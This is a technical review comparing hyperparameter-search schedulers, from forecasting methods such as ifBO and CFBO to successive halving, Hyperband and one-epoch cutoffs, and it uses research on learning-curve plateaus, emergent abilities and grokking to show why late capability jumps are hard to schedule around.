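At each step, ifBO draws a horizon h, anywhere from one increment to the length of a full run, and a threshold T above the best score so far. It then gives one increment of training to the candidate most likely to exceed T after h more increments, or at the end of its run if that comes sooner.

The threshold T exceeds the best score by between 0.01% and 10% of the gap between that score and a perfect one, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If the best score is 58, T lies between 58.004 and 62.2. Suppose A and B from the invented example have had three increments each and score 58 and 48. A horizon of one increment and a low threshold favour A, because A will score 62 after its next increment and B will score 55. A horizon of seven increments and a threshold of 62 favour B, provided the surrogate's forecast reflects that B's gains are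 shrinking more slowly than A's.

Random draws therefore hedge between small gains soon and large gains later. They don't help D, because a candidate with a forecast of 10 has almost no chance of exceeding 58 at any horizon.

The choice rule seems to matter at least as much as the surrogate. When Rakotoarison and colleagues combined FT-PFN with expected improvement, the results were among the worst of all the variants they tried. They suspect that FT-PFN's wide margins gave the highest expected improvement to the most uncertain candidates, so the search kept exploring when it should have trained a good candidate further. The surrogate does contribute something, since FT-PFN also beat DPL and DyHPO when all three used the random rule. (That comparison is hard on DyHPO, which forecasts only one step ahead.)

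With a budget of 1,000 increments, ifBO found better candidates than DPL and DyHPO on two benchmark families and did about as well as they did on the third.

### Average error and calibration

The three families are LCBench, with small networks trained on 35 tabular datasets; Taskset, with 24 text tasks; and PD1, with 16 tasks, including training Transformers and large image classifiers. Rakotoarison and colleagues gave each surrogate between 400 and 1,800 scores from partial curves and compared its forecasts with the later scores. The table shows their results for 400 scores. Each error is the square root of the median squared error, as a percentage of the scale.

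| | FT-PFN | DPL | DyHPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on LCBench | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| Error on Taskset | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Error on PD1 | 17 | 21 | 32 |
| Log-likelihood on LCBench | 1.9 | −14.6 | −0.5 |
| Log-likelihood on Taskset | 2.9 | −26.0 | −0.5 |
| Log-likelihood on PD1 | 0.9 | −13.4 | −0.6 |
| Seconds to fit and forecast | 0.2 | 17.7 | 16.9 |

FT-PFN is the most accurate on all three benchmarks, though its lead over DPL on Taskset is negligible. Its error on PD1 is 17 points, and still 15 with 1,800 scores, which is large for a scheduler that has to separate good candidates from slightly better ones. A version of FT-PFN that ignores hyperparameters had a slightly lower error of 14 points, so knowing the candidates' hyperparameters did not help on PD1.

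The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the true score, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. A normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1 point that misses by 6 points has a log-likelihood of −14.3, close to DPL's figure on LCBench. DPL's central forecasts are nearly as accurate as FT-PFN's, but the forecasts from its five networks are far too similar.

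DyHPO's log-likelihood is below zero on all three benchmarks. A forecast that treats every score between 0 and 1 as equally likely has a log-likelihood of zero. If all the surrogates used the same 0-to-1 scale, as the squared errors suggest, DyHPO's forecasts were less informative than that uniform forecast.

In the strict sense, calibration means correct coverage, so a 90% interval should contain the truth 90% of the time. Rakotoarison and colleagues measure calibration by log-likelihood, which combines accuracy with appropriate confidence. A good average log-likelihood doesn't guarantee correct coverage, and a surrogate that achieves it can still be badly overconfident about curves with an uncommon shape. This matters most for rules that act on small probabilities. LC-PFN's rule discarded runs at a predicted 5% chance of success, and its failure on NAS-Bench-201 suggests that many of those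 runs had a much better chance.

FT-PFN's forecasts were 10 to 100 times faster than those of DPL and DyHPO on a CPU. In *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a smaller advantage on a GPU, where each step of ifBO was 1.1 to 8 times faster than a step of DPL. Part of the difference is probably that DPL normally only updates its networks between steps, whereas Rakotoarison and colleagues timed a complete fit. Either way, the time saved is small compared with training time. Lee and colleagues report that one epoch of a standard image classifier takes 90 seconds, while a step of ifBO or DPL takes less than a second.

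### Learning from real curves

Lee and colleagues' own scheduler, CFBO, also uses a prior-fitted network, but they train it on real curves from earlier tasks. The network can learn any shape in its training data, including a jump. To get enough examples, they create new curves by averaging pairs of real ones with random weights, which would blur jumps. If one curve jumps at epoch 10 and another at epoch 30, their average has two smaller jumps.

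CFBO is designed to maximise a utility, which is the best score so far minus a penalty for the budget used. In the linear version the utility is y − α(b/B), where y is the best score, b the increments used and B the maximum, which was 300 in the experiments. For each candidate, CFBO finds the number of further increments with the highest expected gain in utility, then trains the candidate whose expected gain is highest. The search ends when utility has fallen too far below its earlier maximum. The allowed fall is larger when the chosen candidate has a good chance of raising the utility again.

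On PD1, Lee and colleagues trained the surrogate on 16 tasks and tested it on seven others. They measured regret, the shortfall from the best achievable utility, as a percentage of the range from worst to best. With no penalty, training on real curves reduced regret from 0.8% to 0.2%. With the heaviest penalty, α = 1/4, it reduced regret from 15.2% to 11.7%. Adding the new choice rule reduced this to 8.5%, and adding the flexible stopping rule reduced it to 1.7%. At the heaviest penalty, then, the two rules together reduced regret more than better forecasts did.

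The stopping rule would make CFBO prone to ending a search during a plateau. At the heaviest linear penalty, 100 increments without improvement reduce utility by 8.3 points. If the surrogate doesn't predict a jump, the estimated chance of recovery is small, and the search is likely to end before the jump occurs.

### How often real curves misbehave

The most careful count of ill-behaved curves comes from the Learning Curves Database 1.1, whose curves show error against training-set size rather than training time. Yan and colleagues call a curve ill-behaved if its error rises significantly anywhere as data increase, or if it violates diminishing returns, meaning that some point on the curve lies above the straight line between an earlier and a later point.

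Yan and colleagues define three more specific patterns. In peaking, the error rises to a local maximum and then falls again. In dipping, the error rises above an earlier level and has not recovered by the end of the curve. A phase transition, the closest of the three to a capability jump, is a sudden improvement that can occur even on a curve that never gets worse. They knew of theoretical studies of phase transitions but no earlier examples on real datasets.

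On 72 curated datasets with unscaled input features, 14.9% of curves were ill-behaved. Peaking occurred in 5.0% and dipping in 6.1%. The tests allow for up to 5% false positives, which could account for the overall rate of peaking. But false positives wouldn't explain why peaking is concentrated in a few algorithms, including linear discriminant analysis, where it occurred in 37.5% of curves.

Yan and colleagues' significance tests cover only peaks and dips, so the best indication of phase transitions is which algorithms show them. One is TabNet, a neural network for tables of data. Its learning curves broke the pattern of diminishing returns on 72% of the datasets, and they attribute most of these cases to phase transitions. They suspect that TabNet's default settings don't suit small datasets.

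The multilayer perceptron, a standard neural network, also showed phase transitions. Standardising the input features, which is routine practice, cut its share of ill-behaved curves from 29% to 7%. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore come from poor settings, but a scheduler still has to handle it because a hyperparameter search will try many poor settings.

Ill-behaved curves are much harder to fit. Yan and colleagues fitted a four-parameter power law to every curve that wasn't flat, and the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for curves that got worse somewhere as for those that didn't. The gap was similar between curves that broke the pattern of diminishing returns and those that followed it. The researchers measured this error on the points they had fitted, so it shows that the formula has the wrong shape for these curves, and forecasts of unseen points could be worse.

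For model selection, they compared two groups of five algorithms, one whose curves often cross and one whose curves rarely do. They used successive halving, which repeatedly drops the worst candidates and gives the rest more data. It almost always chose the best or second-best algorithm when crossings were rare, but less often when they were common. Well-behaved curves can cross too, as A and B do in the invented example.

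## Do schedulers that forecast beat simpler rules?

Schedulers that forecast usually beat training every candidate to the end, but there is much less evidence that they beat rules that rank candidates by their current scores. In one careful comparison on small networks, the best rule overall trained every candidate for the same number of epochs and then trained only the top three to the end. These simpler rules are no better than forecasts at keeping a candidate that is still on its plateau, and some are worse than choosing at random.

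### Successive halving and ASHA

Successive halving, which Jamieson and Talwalkar proposed for hyperparameter search in 2015, gives every candidate a little training, keeps the best half, doubles the training for each survivor, and repeats until one candidate is left. It forecasts nothing. Later versions often keep a third or a quarter. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, give a standard schedule that starts with 81 candidates and keeps a third of them at each cut:

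| Epochs reached | Candidates | Extra epochs each | Extra epochs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 2 | 54 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 27 | 3 | 18 | 54 |
| 81 | 1 | 54 | 54 |

The search takes 297 epochs if the scheduler resumes saved runs, or 405 if it restarts each survivor from scratch. Training all 81 candidates to the end would take 6,561 epochs, 22 times as many as the search with resumed runs.

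On a cluster, every cut must wait for the slowest run while the other machines sit idle. Liam Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, removed the wait with an asynchronous version called ASHA. Whenever a machine is free, ASHA checks each level of training, from the longest down, for a paused candidate whose score is in the top third of the scores recorded there so far. If it finds one, it trains that candidate up to the next level. Otherwise it starts a new candidate.

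Some of these promotions are mistakes, because better candidates arrive later. The ASHA paper estimates about √n mistakes among n candidates at the lowest level, or 9 for 81 candidates and 100 for 10,000, so the share of mistakes shrinks as the search grows. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that ASHA often does much better in practice than the version that waits.

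ASHA never permanently discards a candidate. One that misses the top third is paused, and it can still move up later if enough weaker candidates join its level. But a paused candidate gets no training, so one that scores poorly because it hasn't jumped yet can't improve its score while it waits.

### A candidate that jumps at epoch 30

Suppose one of the 81 candidates would finish best if fully trained, but stays at chance level until its performance jumps at epoch 30. All four cuts come before the jump. If its rank at each cut is random, it survives each cut with probability 1/3, and all four with probability 1/81.

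A candidate that jumps late is more likely to be eliminated if chance-level scores rank last. The first cut, after one epoch, keeps 27 candidates, so it eliminates the late jumper whenever at least 27 others have risen above chance. The cut after epoch 27 keeps only one, so a single rival above chance is enough to eliminate the late jumper.

If a candidate's early rank carries no information about it, halving is worse than random search, which picks candidates at random and trains each to the end. Halving completes one run per 297 epochs and random search one per 81, so random search is 3.7 times as likely to finish that candidate for the same compute. If the candidate stands out from the first epoch, halving is 22 times as likely to finish it. A developer therefore can't tell how aggressively to cut without knowing which kind of candidate the best one is.

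Hyperband hedges by running several halving schedules in turn, each with new random candidates. With a maximum of 81 epochs per run, there are five:

| Schedule | Candidates at the start | First cut | Epochs, with resumed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | 81 | after epoch 1 | 297 |
| Second | 27 | after epoch 3 | 243 |
| Third | 9 | after epoch 9 | 189 |
| Fourth | 6 | after epoch 27 | 270 |
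| Most cautious | 5 | none | 405 |

Only the most cautious schedule is sure to keep a candidate that jumps at epoch 30, since even the fourth schedule makes its cut at epoch 27. But the most cautious schedule tries only five candidates. The chance that at least one of them jumps late is about 6% if one in 81 possible settings produces a late jump, and 41% if one in ten does.

This limited protection takes a lot of compute. A full cycle uses 1,404 epochs, almost five times as many as the most aggressive schedule alone, and the cautious schedule accounts for 29% of the total. Random search could complete 17 runs in the same number of epochs. If one run in 81 is a late jumper, those 17 would include one about 19% of the time.

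Whether it is worth hedging across schedules, as Hyperband does, depends on the task. In the Hyperband paper, Li and colleagues first tuned LeNet, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits. The second most aggressive schedule did best, and Hyperband came close to it without needing the schedule to be chosen in advance. They then tuned a larger network on three harder image datasets. Repeating the most aggressive schedule far outperformed everything else on two of them and nearly tied for first on the third. On one of the two, CIFAR-10, this schedule first dropped candidates after about 120 of up to 30,000 updates, less than a third of an epoch, so the good candidates must have stood out almost immediately.

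Yan and colleagues found a case, with learning curves over dataset size, where delaying the first cut did help. Halving did worse on their group of algorithms whose curves cross frequently, but the gap narrowed when the first cut came at 59 training examples instead of earlier. They infer that the crossings that matter probably happen very early. A slightly later first cut protects candidates that are slow only briefly, but a plateau lasting more than a third of the run is a much harder problem.

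### A single cut after one epoch

Halving eliminates candidates in a series of cuts, each based on better information than the last. Egele and colleagues asked whether the later cuts are worthwhile. Their alternative, i-Epoch, trains every candidate for i epochs and then trains the best three to the end. With i = 1, this is the one-epoch rule described above, which succeeded on 17 datasets.

They compared i-Epoch with three rules that decide when to stop each candidate. The first is a version of halving that continues a run only if its score is among the best seen so far at the same epoch. The second is LC-PFN, and the third is an extrapolation method that fits a single growth formula to each curve and samples its possible continuations. They ran every rule on the same random stream of 200 candidates and ended every search by training the top three to the full 100 epochs. They repeated each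 search 10 times.

All the networks were fully connected, and the datasets had between 748 and 70,000 examples. Thirteen of the 17 datasets were classification tasks, for which the networks had 1 to 20 layers and were trained with learning rates from 0.00001 to 10.

The one-epoch rule trained 200 candidates for one epoch each and then retrained three finalists from scratch, which took 500 epochs per search. Training all 200 to the end took 20,000. The formula method used about a tenth as many epochs as full training, while LC-PFN saved almost none on most datasets. On at least five datasets, the one-epoch rule needed about half as many epochs as the formula method, with little or no loss of performance.

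The extrapolation methods used nearly the same number of epochs whether the confidence required to discard a run was 50% or 95%. Egele and colleagues suspect that the forecasts understate their uncertainty, which fits LC-PFN's overconfidence on NAS-Bench-201.

To compare the rules over all their settings, they plotted final error against epochs used, on logarithmic scales, and measured the area covered by each rule's best trade-offs. The table gives this area as a share of the area covered by all the rules together, averaged here over the 17 datasets.

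| Rule | Average share | Lowest | Highest | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-Epoch | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Halving | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 8 |
| Formula extrapolation | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 5 |
| LC-PFN | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 5 |

I-Epoch has the largest area on 16 of the 17 datasets, but this measure favours it. Only a rule's best results count towards the area, and i-Epoch, with 100 settings, has many more chances of a lucky result than a rule with five. The area also increases when a rule offers a wider choice of trade-offs, though a developer needs only one. The other rules hardly ever beat i-Epoch on error and epochs at the same time, which is more convincing evidence in its favour.

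The differences in final performance were often tiny. On one regression dataset, the different values of i changed the result by less than 0.1% of the error of a model that always predicts the average. But on at least four datasets, the one-epoch rule's final result was significantly worse than that of a search that used more compute.

The wide range of settings probably made early discarding easier. On three of the classification datasets, about 80% of the candidates did worse than a model that always guesses the most common class. One epoch may be enough to separate networks that can learn from those that can't, but not to rank 200 sensible designs. Egele and colleagues tested only random search, and they counted epochs instead of running time.

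In the 81-candidate example, a single cut after epoch 1 takes 81 + 3 × 80 = 321 epochs if the finalists resume. That is 24 more than halving takes, but it completes three runs instead of one. A late jumper with a random rank survives with probability 1/27, three times its chance under halving. Halving's additional cuts help only if the scores at epochs 3, 9 and 27 are informative, and for this candidate they aren't. To be sure of seeing the jump, the developer would have to make the single cut at epoch 31 or later, which would take at least 2,661 epochs.

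### Why the comparisons disagree

Most of the gains claimed for forecasting come from comparisons with something other than a simpler rule. LC-PFN's speed-ups of 2 to 6 times were relative to training every run to the end. Egele and colleagues point out that formula extrapolation would have looked dominant in their own results too if they had left out the one-epoch rule. The schedulers that ifBO beat, DPL and DyHPO, also forecast, so its lead over them can't show whether forecasting is worthwhile.

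However, a surrogate can help in ways that the test by Egele and colleagues excludes. They gave every rule the same stream of candidates to isolate the decision to discard. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) similarly fixes the candidates and their recorded runs, so only the elimination decisions differ. Freeze-thaw schedulers also use their surrogate to choose which new candidates to start, and they can return to a paused run. Some of their advantage may come from better candidates rather than better discarding.

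In the Hyperband paper, Li and colleagues compared Hyperband with a forecasting method that could choose its candidates. This method combined SMAC, a Bayesian optimizer, with Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter's rule for ending poor runs by extrapolating their learning curves. Each method had a budget of 50 full runs, and they repeated each search 10 times. SMAC with extrapolation beat Hyperband on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Hyperband won on CIFAR-10 and on a set of rotated digits, and it was five times faster on the digits. Overall, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search, while SMAC with extrapolation was at most 7 times as fast. The result is clear for 2016, but it is weak evidence about newer surrogates, which forecast better and much faster.

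Results can also depend on who runs the comparison. Fabolas, a Bayesian optimizer that learns from training on subsets of the data, beat Hyperband in its developers' experiments. In the ASHA paper, Li and colleagues report that Hyperband beat Fabolas under what they call "an appropriate experimental setup". Each group was testing its own method, so both results are less reliable than a test by outsiders would be.

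Forecasts also need data. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (2025) replaces current scores with predicted ones at each cut, using a surrogate model trained on complete curves as well as partial ones. In the 81-candidate example, one complete run takes 81 epochs, more than a quarter of the total for the whole halving search. The same compute could be used for a more cautious schedule. Reusing curves from earlier searches would avoid this extra training if the new curves resemble the old ones.

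A better formula may not change the outcome much, because a scheduler needs only the ranking of the runs, and an error that shifts every forecast by the same amount doesn't change that ranking. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) compared four formulas and a weighted mixture of them for models whose data change over time. All five needed about the same share of the data to reach the target selection quality.

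### Which score to rank by

Changing the score that successive halving uses to discard runs can matter as much as changing the scheduler. Most practitioners use validation loss, since the aim is to do well on new data. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared it with training loss in *A Systematic Study on Early Stopping Metrics in HPO*, running successive halving and Hyperband on nine tasks with 1,000 repetitions of each setting.

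Training loss often worked better. On the three image tasks of NAS-Bench-201, its final accuracy was 0.72 percentage points higher on average and 24.76 points higher in the most extreme case. The largest average gain in the main comparison was 3.1 points, on CIFAR-100. On the two LCBench tasks, the differences were smaller, and their direction depended on the number of epochs. Training loss was ahead by 0.21 and 0.07 points with at most 15 epochs per run, but behind by 0.35 and 0.07 points with 45.

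Guan and colleagues conclude that validation loss becomes more useful as budgets grow. That is plausible, because a network that trains for longer has more time to memorise its training data, which makes its training loss a worse guide to performance on new data. But in the published comparison, the share of candidates kept at each cut also rises, from a third at the smaller budgets to three quarters at the larger ones, so the gentler cuts could be part of the explanation.

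Adding a measure of the uncertainty in each network's predictions improved results by up to a further 4%. This measure is different from a surrogate's uncertainty about the rest of the curve and requires no forecast.

Neither of the scores they compared is accuracy. For a candidate whose accuracy jumps late, whether to rank by loss or by accuracy could be the most important choice. If its loss falls while its accuracy is stuck at chance, ranking by loss might keep it when ranking by accuracy would not.

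### Noisy scores in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and a policy's score is its return, the average total reward per attempt at the task. The return often falls after rising, and a few attempts give only a rough estimate of it.

In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) tested how this noise affects successive halving, which dropped the worse half of the runs at each cut. They did 30 training runs on each of seven simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk. The runs for a task differed only in their random seed, so the scheduler was choosing between lucky and unlucky runs of one design.

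They tried several ways of scoring a run. The simplest estimated the latest policy's return from recent training attempts. Another used the same kind of training data to pick the best policy so far. A third used five separate test attempts for each policy it checked, and kept the total resources for testing to about 20% of those for training. As a reference, they also ran halving with much more accurate scores, based on 500 attempts per policy.

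Both methods that relied on training data gave more compute to poor policies, and less to good ones, than the reference did. On Walker2d, a walking task where performance often dropped during training, the policies they selected typically achieved less than three quarters of the reference's improvement over the worst policy. With separate tests, the figure was close to 100%. Using less than 20% of the budget for testing did little harm on most tasks, but on a swimming task it worsened both the allocation of compute and the final choice of policy.

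Echevarrieta and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. The reference is also not the best possible scheduler, because halving with accurate scores can still drop a run that would have improved later. A noisier search can keep such a run by luck and beat the reference, so they had to cap their accuracy measure at 100%. The experiments therefore measure the harm done by noisy scores, which separate testing reduces. Separate testing would not help the candidate that jumps at epoch 30, because its true score is at chance level at every cut.

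## When do capabilities appear abruptly during training?

Some capability jumps come only from the way a test awards points, and the improvement looks gradual under a finer-grained score. Others remain under a finer-grained score because the probability of the right answer rises sharply within a short stretch of training. These jumps happen at different times in different runs of the same design, and in some runs they never happen. Much of the debate has been about jumps between finished models of different sizes, but a scheduler would face jumps within a single run.

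### The 2022 claim and the 2023 reply

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

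A plateau can also mislead developers. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 was still at chance with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. PaLM later scored above chance with the same general architecture and about eight times the training compute, so the design could do the task but needed more scale.

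Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from all-or-nothing scoring. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Exact match gives a point only if every token of the answer is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For answers of 20 tokens, this gives:

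| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 6 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

Raising accuracy per token from 80% to 95% lifts exact match from about 1% to 36%, although the number of wrong tokens only falls from four to one. If the rows are five successive increments of a training run, accuracy per token gains 10, 10, 5 and 4 points, which fits the pattern of diminishing returns built into most surrogates. Exact match gains 1, 11, 24 and 46 points. A small test makes the early part look even flatter, since a model with an exact match of 0.08% will usually score zero on 100 questions.

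Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in neighbouring tokens are not independent, but treating them as independent fitted their data fairly well. They had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump with model size. When they counted the edits needed to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

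They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading, which gives a point only if the model's top choice is correct. This is suggestive, but showing that 92% of the jumps would vanish under another score would require rescoring the outputs. They could do that only for GPT-3 on the two arithmetic tasks and for LaMDA on some BIG-Bench tasks.

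The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make small cumulative improvements look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was falling in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be right in every token.

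### A plateau that survives a finer score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. Scores on eight benchmarks improved smoothly from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems), all three models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss had fallen to about 2.2.

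To test whether grading caused the plateau, they rescored the two exams by the probability the model assigned to the correct option. This continuous score also stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold.

Du and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but they point out that a better score need not mean better answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one random option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve while the model learns nothing about the answers. In the earlier dispute, LaMDA's jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, and part of that smooth improvement might have been LaMDA becoming less overconfident.

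Du and colleagues suspect that the four flat benchmarks are harder than the eight smooth ones. The plateau probably doesn't mean that the models had yet to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions, because one of the smooth benchmarks, a reading test called RACE, has much the same format.

A plateau is not always followed by a jump, as scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. The plateau is a problem for a scheduler whether or not a jump follows. Du and colleagues trained another 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and all of them finished close to chance on the four hard benchmarks. Ranking those models by MMLU would have reflected only noise, although their scores on the other eight benchmarks were different enough to distinguish them.

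### Jumps inside single runs

The most direct evidence of abrupt learning within a run comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used Pythia, a public family of language models with 154 checkpoints saved over 143,000 training steps. It covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

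Each task gave the model a single piece of text and had it predict the next token. In the copying task, the text was a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. The other tasks were repeating an unusual word split seen earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence must refer to. Baherwani and colleagues counted a capability as present once the correct token was the model's most likely prediction, and searched for the first checkpoint where this was true.

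That definition uses a threshold, which could make a gradual change look abrupt, so they also plotted the probability of the correct token. It stayed very low for most of the time before the capability appeared, then rose abruptly between one checkpoint and the next. From step 1,000 onwards the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the rise took at most about 0.7% of the full run.

Models with the same architecture and settings learned to copy at widely different points in training depending on the seed, and some of the smaller ones never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds succeeded. Larger models also learned earlier on average. A curve of copying ability against model size would hide the variation between runs of the same size and show an ability that small models lack and large ones have.

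Probability is continuous but not proportional to loss, so a steady fall in loss could look like a sudden late improvement. If the loss on a token fell steadily from 7 to 1, its probability would rise from 0.1% to 37%, with almost two thirds of that rise in the last sixth of the fall. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) avoids this problem for a closely related skill, copying, by measuring it in nats, the natural-logarithm units of loss. It measures how much better Pythia models predict random sequences when these repeat. This advantage was 0.02 nats after 1.07 billion tokens and 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint examined. The change was similarly sharp in all five sets of models, although an internal signal had begun to rise earlier.

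That jump came within the first 1% of training, so a scheduler with reasonably large increments would never detect it. Other skills take longer. Baherwani and colleagues trained their own 160-million-parameter models on different data, and none could do the copying task after 5,000 steps.

An acquired skill can also fade. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the attention score associated with copying rose to 0.93 and later fell to 0.36. Baherwani and colleagues assumed that a model keeps any capability it gains, and they report that this held in their tests, so such reversals may be uncommon.

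### What changes at the jump

Baherwani and colleagues trace the jumps to attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on each earlier token. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights over the earlier tokens. To copy a string, for example, one head can learn to attend to the previous token and another to find where the current token occurred before.

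They tested this by patching, which means replacing part of one model's computation with the corresponding part from another. The procedure was:

1. Take the last checkpoint without the capability and the first one with it.
2. Run the test text through the later checkpoint and record the attention pattern of every head.
3. Run the same text through the earlier checkpoint, but force one head to use its later pattern, and note how much the probability of the correct token rises. Repeat for every head.
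4. Choose the 16 heads with the largest effects and force all of them to use their later patterns together.

With these patterns in place, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the difference in probability. The rest of the network could therefore already do most of the task but lacked the information about where to attend. Patching only one or two heads had a weaker effect.

The 16 heads were selected on the same text used for the test, so some of the effect could be specific to that text. As a check, the heads selected on several copying examples were compared in the 410-million-parameter models. The overlap between examples averaged 23%, against 5% for randomly chosen heads, so the heads are partly shared but far from identical.

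Artificial tasks, where the correct attention pattern is known, give stronger evidence. In one, a small transformer was given 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more, each of which depended on three of the first 16. Its training loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped sharply, and each drop came when the model learned which inputs determined one of the outputs. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the model's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

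In another task, the model had to predict rows of cells, where each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The rule was equally simple for long and short rows, but plateaus grew with row length. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With biased attention, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at any row length.

Plateau length depends on settings that a hyperparameter search would vary. More attention heads led to faster learning on both artificial tasks. On the bit task, a single-layer model solved the task, but models with 8 or 12 layers hadn't solved it after 10,000 steps. A scheduler that compares architectures partway through training may be comparing how soon they leave the plateau rather than how good they will eventually be.

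All this evidence concerns elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated capabilities appear in the same way. It seems settled, though, that scoring can't explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported cases, but that sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and in the losses on individual examples.

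### One design, two outcomes

Ten seeds are enough to show that timing varies, but too few to show how the outcomes are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs handling the longer numbers well and others mostly failing, even though runs of the same size differed only in their seed.

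This can create a jump in a curve plotted against model size even when the probability of success rises steadily. Suppose 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% of runs succeed at four increasing sizes. The most common result changes from failure to success between the second size and the third, and a developer who trains one model per size will probably see a jump somewhere. In the addition experiment, too, the most common score jumped at a certain size while the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually.

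There was also a real threshold at a much smaller size. No single-layer model managed the longer numbers, however wide it was, but a few runs succeeded once the models had three layers. A trial below that size would not show whether a larger version of the design could succeed.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the two clusters. They averaged the loss on each answer's worst token, a continuous counterpart of exact match, over all the answers and still found the clusters.

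They then tested Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, on MMLU. Pretraining a model 80 times would have cost too much, so they made 80 copies of a pretrained model, reset each copy's last attention layer and output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter copies split into a cluster near 0% accuracy, which had failed to learn the answer format, and a cluster at or above 25%, the level of random guessing. The split was also statistically significant when they measured loss instead of accuracy. With more than 20% MMLU questions, every copy scored around chance or better, as did every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with only 10%.

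Restarting two layers introduces less variation than a fresh pretraining run, and learning an answer format is a modest capability. But the experiment shows that a small change in data or size can move a design from mostly failing, through a range where success depends on chance, to succeeding reliably.

In a third experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler one based on word order. On a separate test, models that had learned the grammatical rule scored 100% and those that had learned the simpler one scored 0%. With 80 seeds for each depth, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. A developer who trained one model of each depth would usually conclude that six layers are better, but could conclude the opposite if the six-layer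 model scored 0%.

### Grokking

Grokking is a capability jump on new data long after a model has memorised its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered it in small transformers that learned tables of arithmetic operations. Their best-known example used division modulo 97, where only the remainder after division by 97 counts. The model trained on half of the possible equations and had to fill in the other half. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the model had to work out the structure for itself.

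Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. On a halving schedule with the same proportions as the 81-epoch example, the first two cuts in a million-step run would come after about 12,000 and 37,000 steps, well inside the plateau.

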